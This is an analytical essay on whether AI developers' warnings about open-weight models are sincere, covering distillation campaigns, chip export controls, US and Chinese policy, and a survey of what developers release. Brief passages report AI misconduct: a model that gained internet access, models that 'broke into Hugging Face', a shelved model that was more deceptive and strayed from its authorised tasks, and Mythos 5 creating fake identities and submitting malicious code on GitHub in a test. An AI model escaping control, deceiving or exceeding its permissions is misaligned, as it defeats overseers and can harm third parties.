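Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals commit 100 frauds with closed models and 300 with open ones. If providers trace 60% of the closed-model frauds and investigators trace 5% of the open-model frauds, the public record will contain 60 cases with closed models and 15 with open ones. Closed models will seem four times as dangerous, even though criminals used open models three times as often.

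The bias can also run the other way. Providers catch only some of the misuse on their services and can choose what to publish. Reporting a foiled attack can make a company's monitoring look good, but reporting a missed one may embarrass the company. The bias is probably smallest for sexual images, because the image itself is evidence of the harm even if nobody knows which model made it. It is probably largest for hacking, because a victim may see the damage and never learn that the attacker used a model. Studies that start from a sample of victims and trace the tools used against them would be more informative than counts of banned accounts.

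The lack of records also makes it easy to blame AI without evidence, and critics of the AI companies can exaggerate the risk too. In October 2026 hackers attacked supermarket refrigerators in France, and Gary Marcus, one such critic, wrote that AI agents may have helped. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) found little sign of this. Security experts had told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson also objects to grouping such cases with deepfakes and the suspected use of Chinese models in attacks on Japan, because this makes separate threats look like one large one.

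Firmer evidence that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws came that month. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They planned to distribute the repair before announcing the flaws, but the news got out more than six hours early. One security team independently found one of the flaws on the night it heard that something was coming. This matches the turbulent period that Anthropic predicted, although the finders reported the flaws instead of using them, and the model was closed and publicly sold.

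### Acts that cost something

A company that believes its warnings should sometimes give up money or time because of them. Doing so is stronger evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be less likely to do the same. Suppose someone thinks a company is 50% likely to be sincere. If sincere companies would shelve a certain model 60% of the time and insincere ones 20%, seeing it shelved should raise the estimate to 75%. If insincere companies would instead shelve it 50% of the time because it is also a poor product, the estimate should rise only to about 55%.

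On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Both decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race, and both applied a safety standard to its own products. But the company had commercial reasons too. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, and few customers would want to pay for such a model. The pause lasted 11 days and came two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, when another escape would have been very damaging. The decisions are moderate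 evidence that OpenAI takes the danger from its closed models seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether it overstates the danger of other companies' open models.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, though the restriction also brought it much publicity. Fort notes that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it supplies the service itself. By August, its revenue was running at about $4 million every half hour. The lost sales probably cost Anthropic more than the credits and donations, but it has not said how large they were.

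Anthropic has also published unflattering results about its own model. In a July 2026 test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. A company that only wanted to frighten people about its competitors' models would have little reason to describe its own so bluntly. The admission is consistent with wanting everyone to regard powerful AI as dangerous, but that warning would sweep in closed models too.

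Developing ever stronger models is the conduct hardest to reconcile with these fears. Amodei raised this objection himself in 2023 and answered that AI's benefits could be enormous, that stopping would hand the technology to America's adversaries, and that a company needs the best models to study their dangers. A sincere person could believe all of this, but a company that cared only about profit could say the same, so the argument is not evidence of sincerity.

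### When open developers understate the risk

Companies that publish weights have a reason to understate the danger. Eiras and colleagues quote Meta as claiming in 2023 that "it's safer" to release models. As quoted, the claim doesn't depend on how capable the model is, whereas Amodei's forecast from the same month depended on future progress and a lack of safeguards.

The same four questions apply to reassurances. Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2, which gives some support to the claim that openness makes people safer. But researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket promise of safety. A developer's silence about serious risks is also little evidence of safety if it has published no thorough tests, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had published none when they released models in 2025.

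Companies that sell security tools have an interest here too. AISLE gains if customers believe they don't need a restricted model from Anthropic. Fort was open about the limits of his first test and published the false alarms after a critic found one, but other people cited the result, without mentioning those limits, as proof that Mythos was nothing special.

Some open developers have also put themselves at a disadvantage because of the danger. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, though both companies may have hoped to discourage a US ban on Chinese models. Still, they compete with Anthropic and OpenAI and would gain from convincing customers that the danger is imaginary, so their precautions are better evidence that the hacking risk is real than another warning from a closed developer would be.

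## What the companies asked governments for

A safety law can favour closed developers without mentioning open models. Required tests take a bigger share of a small company's budget, although a large open developer such as Meta can afford them. Duties that continue after release are a more serious obstacle. If a law requires developers to monitor how people use a model, or to withdraw it when it proves dangerous, a closed provider can comply at some expense, but an open developer can't once people have downloaded the weights. Such a law amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covers. Both kinds of developer can, however, test a model before release and publish the results. Whether a proposal would shield closed companies from competition therefore depends on which duties it imposes.

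### The dispute of July 2026

US officials had considered restricting Chinese open models a year before Kimi K3 appeared. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee, so this condition would have worked much like a ban. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans. In June 2026 a government panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's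 *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later Axios reported that momentum for a ban was growing again, partly because some opponents had left the administration. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". That week Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But Kratsios also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

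The industry letter defending open weights appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, became its best-known advocate. In the text Microsoft published, the signatories opposed premature restrictions and asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. Nvidia sells that computing power and Microsoft rents it out, so the requests also matched the two companies' interests. The ban under discussion concerned Chinese models, but the letter doesn't mention China, as CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out.

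Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend after first abstaining. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic still refused to sign. On 27 July Amodei published a statement that opposed a ban and asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests.

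His denial addresses only part of the accusation, because a company can oppose a ban and still ask for restrictions that hurt its competitors. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that such restrictions would lock in the two companies' market position. OpenAI's signature on the letter doesn't show that it had stopped asking for them, since the letter allows for action against unlawful copying.

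The day after his statement, Amodei also signed a petition with more than 1,000 other employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Slowing that work would restrain Anthropic and OpenAI before most of their competitors, so the petition fits poorly with the idea that these companies want rules only for others. But the signatories asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown, and they gave up little by signing.

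### What Washington decided

The US government didn't ban Chinese open models. The Decoder reported that officials had debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After the outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive. The voluntary testing framework the White House settled on in August covers only closed models. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

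Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Meanwhile, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

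On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China took a much more alarmed view in a joint report. They compared Chinese models to the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later paid billions to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. Closed developers would gain from the restrictions on Chinese models but face more competition from the American ones.

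Some of the committees' evidence came from a closed developer. They cite an American company's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which matches the claim Anthropic's researchers made in September. They also cite the government's rating of the model and a series of breaches at South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, an open model has already been used in real attacks, but barring American businesses from using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped that attacker.

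A ban would have hurt American users more directly. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, which signed the July letter, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese model developer, so a ban would have cost Alibaba no revenue from them.

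The harshest restriction of the year applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it hadn't succeeded by June. The order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

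### Chips

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. In Anthropic's July statement, he argued that China makes too few chips of its own to build models more powerful than American ones. His main reason is military, but he added that chip controls slow the training of dangerous models in places where American law doesn't apply.

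The controls would help every American company that competes with Moonshot or Alibaba, including open developers such as Meta and Amazon, but Nvidia would lose sales. Nvidia's interest in the question became more obvious in November, when Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

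On 16 November the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. Anthropic had asked Congress in June to limit China's access to American computing power. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal, so the rule is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

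The rule could slow open releases considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new model is two months behind the closed frontier when it comes out, roughly as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Just before the next release, the lag is:

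lag at release + months between releases

The lag peaks at 8 months (2 + 6) with a release every six months, and at 14 months with a release every 12. The longer lag would give defenders more time to repair software, unless another open developer filled the gap, as Amazon or Z.ai might well do.

China's commerce ministry called this kind of policy an attempt to monopolise computing power. Another objection is that the controls may encourage the open releases that worry Amodei. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users. The controls also give Chinese developers more reason to copy American models through distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that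 growing use of this technique could undercut the controls.

### Distillation

Anthropic's most specific accusations are about distillation. In February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already complained to lawmakers that month about Chinese companies' "efforts to free-ride" on American models (The Express Tribune, 2026). In April Kratsios promised in a memo that the government would work with American companies to identify such campaigns (Associated Press, 2026).

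On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about what it called "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said that people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The exchanges focused on programming and carrying out long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

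That works out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could reach that number, so a provider might notice nothing odd about any one account. This helps explain why Anthropic also asked Congress to clarify antitrust law so that American labs could share information about such campaigns (RANE, 2026). Sharing would make the campaigns easier to spot, but it would also give the largest closed developers a reason to coordinate, so the law should allow them to share only security information.

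Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that Alibaba used the results to improve its Qwen models. The agencies are better witnesses than Anthropic because they don't sell models. But they work for a government that is competing with China, and they may have relied partly on the American companies' records.

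Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, Euronext reported. China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the agencies' allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, also report the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. That argument doesn't address whether Alibaba's staff used thousands of fake accounts.

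It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Assuming each of Alibaba's exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, the campaign collected about 58 billion, less than 0.4% of the 15.1 trillion that the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model. Claude's answers therefore couldn't have replaced pre-training, but fine-tuning needs far less data, and good answers from a stronger model could be very useful for it. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

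Closed developers would gain most from a crackdown on distillation, because it would stop competitors from training rival models on their models' outputs. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This argument is weak for open models, since users can remove their safeguards anyway. Amodei argues more convincingly that distillation gives Chinese developers stronger models than their chips would otherwise allow, which would shorten the time defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

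Critics answer that distillation is standard practice. They also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's lonely island*. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't make the fake accounts acceptable. Axios reports a more serious objection from supporters of open models, who say that treating distillation as theft could also restrict independently developed models. An honest developer might struggle to prove it hadn't distilled another company's model, because the web is full of text that other companies' models wrote.

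A narrow rule against fraudulent accounts would avoid most of this problem, and both sides could support it. The signatories of the July letter accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying, and Amodei endorsed that passage. Existing export law may not be enough, because querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model", as Kevin Wolf, a former senior export official, told Fortune (2026). The June order against Anthropic, however, treated foreigners' access to its models as an export. Companies can also protect themselves without new laws. Zhou reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

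### Mandatory tests

Amodei's demand for mandatory safety tests could affect American open developers more than either of the other two demands, because an open model would probably have to pass with its safeguards removed. He would apply the tests to both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

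Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Both companies sell closed models and could gain from rules that slow open ones, so this shared interest doesn't explain why only Anthropic supported the stricter bill.

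Repeated tests would also be less useful for open models, because a developer that learned of a new danger after release could only warn people. Warnings could help hospitals and banks prepare, but they can't replace a strict test before release.

Because American law can't make Moonshot test its models, a rule that bound only Meta, Amazon and other American developers might push users toward untested Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models into the American market only if they pass testing, whatever country they come from. This would cover companies like Airbnb and give Chinese developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it wouldn't stop criminals from getting the weights.

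Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons. This hope has some basis. Webster notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

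### How laws treat open weights

Few of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed would stop a developer from publishing weights, but some impose duties that an open developer could not carry out.

| Rule | Status | Example of a duty | Can an open developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Track and report serious incidents, for the most powerful models | Partly |
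| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Be able to shut down copies under its own control | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported | Proposed | Independent tests every six months | Yes, but it can't recall a model that fails |
| White House framework | Voluntary | None for open models | – |

The EU's AI Act exempts general-purpose models from some documentation duties if their weights are public and their licence is free and open-source. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because some large companies need a separate agreement. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but an open developer will never hear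 about many of the incidents that happen on other people's machines.

A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is:

6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the limit. Distillation makes such limits less reliable because it can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing. The European Commission can deal with this by designating a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

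California's SB 1047 came closest to imposing an impossible duty. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and an early version seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy. After supporters of open models protested, legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care that others couldn't easily modify their models to cause a catastrophe, which is much harder to prevent when the weights are published.

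OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The fight better matches the worry of policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed that year, who feared that industry would weaken the rules. It doesn't fit the simple claim that large companies use safety law to crush small ones, since three of the largest tried to stop this bill.

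SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, contains no shutdown duty. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, whether or not they publish the weights. The revenue threshold exempts small developers from these requirements, so the usual complaint that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on them mostly doesn't apply. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

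The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, published a year before Kimi K3, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish. According to Fudan University, it also called for a centre where companies could share information, partly to curb "adversarial data distillation".

China may end up with more direct control over open releases than the United States. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. The commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies on 16 October. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne) reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft doesn't cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps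 or APIs, whereas the American order in June applied to that kind of access. If the final rules require a licence for new open models, Beijing could stop a release before anyone downloads the weights.

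## What developers release and what they withhold

Eiras and colleagues blamed companies' warnings for a skew in what generative AI developers release. In their survey, weights were fairly evenly split between open and closed, but developers were much more secretive about their training data and safety tests.

### The survey of 40 models

Eiras and colleagues examined 40 language models from 2019 to 2023, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemini. They chose most for doing well in users' votes in blind comparisons, academic citations or monthly downloads from Hugging Face, and added others for variety.

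They divided the making of each model into training, evaluation and deployment, and then into 12 parts, each either code or data. Training includes pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, in which developers adjust a model to people's preferences. Evaluation includes tests of general ability and safety. Deployment consists of the weights, which count as data, and the code that runs the model.

Each part was rated from 1 (unpublished) to 5 (published without restrictions). For code, levels 2 to 4 mean that it is published under a licence, from highly restrictive at level 2 to slightly restrictive at level 4. For data, which includes model weights, level 2 means access through a paid API, so GPT-4's weights are at level 2 although nobody can download them.

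The researchers scored each licence out of five, giving one point each for allowing research, any commercial use, free modification, copyrighting a derived work, and publishing that work under a different licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 scored five. Llama 2's licence scored three because it limited modification and didn't allow a different licence for derived works.

The paper shows the overall pattern in a chart. Counting the models in its detailed tables gives these totals, where "published" means that anyone can download the part, even under a restrictive licence:

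| Part | Published | Withheld | Unclear | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that runs the model | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training code | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training data | 14 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Alignment data | 1 | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Safety-test data | 4 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Automatic safety-test code | 0 | 5 | 0 | 35 |

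The popular division of companies into open and closed hides differences in which parts of a model each one releases. Meta published Llama 2's weights but withheld its training data and safety-test data. For a model from 2021, Anthropic published the alignment data and safety-test data under the MIT licence, but not the weights.

The even split in weights partly reflects how the researchers chose the models. They used downloads as a measure, which favoured open models because only a model with published weights can have many downloads. The finding about safety tests rests on few models, since safety-test data applied to only 13 of the 40 and automatic safety-test code to only five. Still, the secrecy about fine-tuning data is clear, and any explanation of the skew has to account for developers who published their weights but withheld the data behind them.

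### The same parts in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the same pattern in 16 notable open releases. None included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The initiative is a nonprofit that sets the usual standard for open-source software. Some releases are fuller, such as K2-Horizon and a Swiss public model that Mozilla praises, but they are exceptions.

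*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from stricter questions and a different set of companies, since only nine questions stayed the same. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which are large drops even for a harder test.

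The five companies whose main model had open weights scored higher on average than the other eight. Much of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The three best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, although one passage of the paper gives 25.3.

The scores for particular subjects are more revealing than the totals. Each figure below is the share of questions on which the company disclosed enough to get a point:

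| Company | Main model's weights | Training data's properties | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 20% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 20% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon | Closed | 0% | 11% | 40% | 60% |
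| Google | Closed | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from only a few questions, so small differences mean little. But Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing in the two columns about how they built their models, while they disclosed much more than Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba about risks and safeguards. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and reported the results when the models came out. So people who want open weights would praise different companies from people who want open safety testing.

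Wan and colleagues studied the companies' main models as of May 2025, so they scored OpenAI on o3 rather than gpt-oss. They also didn't score Moonshot, Z.ai or Nvidia. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, didn't answer their request, and Nvidia declined to take part.

### The strongest models

The even split between open and closed weights does not hold at the top of the rankings. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November. Both models are closed. The best open models reach similar scores some months later.

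Several American companies publish the weights of smaller or weaker models and withhold those of their best ones. Google has published the weights of Gemma but not Gemini, and OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss but not its leading GPT models. Moonshot and DeepSeek, by contrast, publish very large models that are central to their business. But size alone doesn't explain what a company withholds. Mistral published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, and sold access to Mistral Medium 3 without releasing its weights.

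Counting a company's releases can mislead in the safety debate, because a company may publish ten small models that raise no safety concerns and withhold the one that could help someone carry out a serious attack.

### Where the leading open models come from

A timeline of important open-weight models in Lambert's October lecture shows how quickly the leading developers changed. Of the eight models from 2023 and 2024, four came from Meta, two from Mistral and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 onwards, nine were Chinese, and the tenth was gpt-oss. The timeline is one researcher's selection and ends before Amazon published Ergo in December, but the best open model that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also Chinese.

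Chinese models lead in downloads too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads (56% of the total), American models had 723 million (35%) and European models had 163 million (8%).

Alibaba accounts for most of China's lead in downloads. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, China's lead in new downloads could shrink quickly, although people would still have the existing models.

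Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models a smaller share, 41% of the past year's downloads. It counts every kind of model on its site, including many by individuals whose country is unclear, while Lambert and Brand count only prominent language models. So Lambert and Brand's larger figure is better evidence about the models that the safety debate concerns.

### What people use

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models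 from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

To correct for this, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. American developers therefore look stronger among large models than they do in the raw totals. Lambert and Brand want more investment in open models, and this result doesn't obviously help their case because it makes the American position look less desperate.

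OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models, measures use more directly. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks.

These figures leave out most of the market. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and hospitals that run a model on their own machines. Its customers want to switch easily between models, so they may be more willing than others to try a cheap open one. Its older data on open models also cover only the ten most used each month. Meta's share in those data fell from 37.4% to zero in a year because its models dropped out of the top ten, though some people may still have used them.

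*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measures "incredibly imprecise". The big cloud companies probably run many open models for customers, but Lambert hasn't seen them publish separate figures.

Mozilla estimated in July that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of use. Anyone can run an open model without paying its developer, so revenue understates how much people rely on open models. In Mozilla's developer survey, half the respondents used both open and closed models.

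The most complete releases also do not attract the most users. Soon after GLM-5.3 and K2-Horizon came out in September, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* showed about 410,000 downloads for GLM-5.3 and 1,200 for the largest K2-Horizon model. K2-Horizon's count came from its first week, so the gap may have narrowed since. But K2-Horizon scored lower on general ability, and most users probably care more about that than about access to the training data.

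### Developer by developer

The table shows the main developers' positions in late 2026. It draws on Lambert's lecture and Wan and colleagues' index, along with later releases.

| Developer | What anyone can download | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, under Apache 2.0 | Weights of its leading GPT models; training data |
| Anthropic | No Claude weights, though it publishes risk-test results | All Claude weights; training data |
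| Google | Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0 | Gemini weights; training data |
| Meta | Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open, under its own licences | Training data |
| Amazon | Ergo | Weights of Nova Premier |
| Nvidia | Nemotron weights, training methods and much of the data | The rest of the data |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 and many smaller models | Weights of Mistral Medium 3; training data |
| Ai2 | Olmo's weights, data, code, checkpoints and training logs | Very little |
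| Alibaba | Most Qwen models, many under Apache 2.0 | Weights of some top models; training data |
| DeepSeek | Its main models, under MIT | Training data |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Training data |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, under MIT, and GLM-5.3, under its own licence | Training data |

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, is the only developer here that publishes nearly everything, and Anthropic is the only one with no downloadable model in the table. The other ten are in between. Nvidia is closest to Ai2. According to AI World, Nvidia publishes more of its training material than most large companies do.

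### Openwashing

Openwashing means taking credit for openness while withholding the parts or permissions people expect from it. In a session summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described "a flood of models claiming to be" open.

The practice is easy partly because people disagree about what a model's source is. The European Open Source AI Index explains that some people count only the training code, while others think the training data matters just as much. The index lists weights, data, training code, documentation and licences separately rather than giving each model a single yes-or-no label. It also separates the data used for the base model from the data used for the version that people talk to, because a developer could publish the first and not mention the second.

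A company that promises open weights and publishes them has kept its word, even if the release is incomplete. It is openwashing if the company calls that release open source, or claims that outsiders can inspect a model whose training they know almost nothing about.

According to *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had OSI-approved licences. An approved licence alone doesn't make a model open-source AI, because even Apache 2.0 can't give people data that the developer never published.

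Other licences limit what people may do even once they have the weights. Lambert points out that the terms for Google's first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict use remotely. Google dropped those terms for Gemma 4. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but then required a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion that want to use GLM-5.3. Meta's Muse Spark Open has a $20 million revenue condition like Kimi K3's. Many of these conditions have never come before a court.

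James Landay of Stanford, quoted by Stanford HAI, argues that without a model's training data, researchers can't study how it acquired its cultural assumptions or properly check how fairly it represents different groups. Landay has a stake in this argument because he wants universities to build fully open models, but it is correct, since testing a finished model can reveal a bias without showing where it came from.

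### What the missing safety data hides

Published weights let outsiders run their own safety tests. Government testers measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability on their own servers, without relying on Z.ai's results. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the provider for access, and the provider can change the model between tests. Independent testing partly makes up for the poor safety reporting of some open developers.

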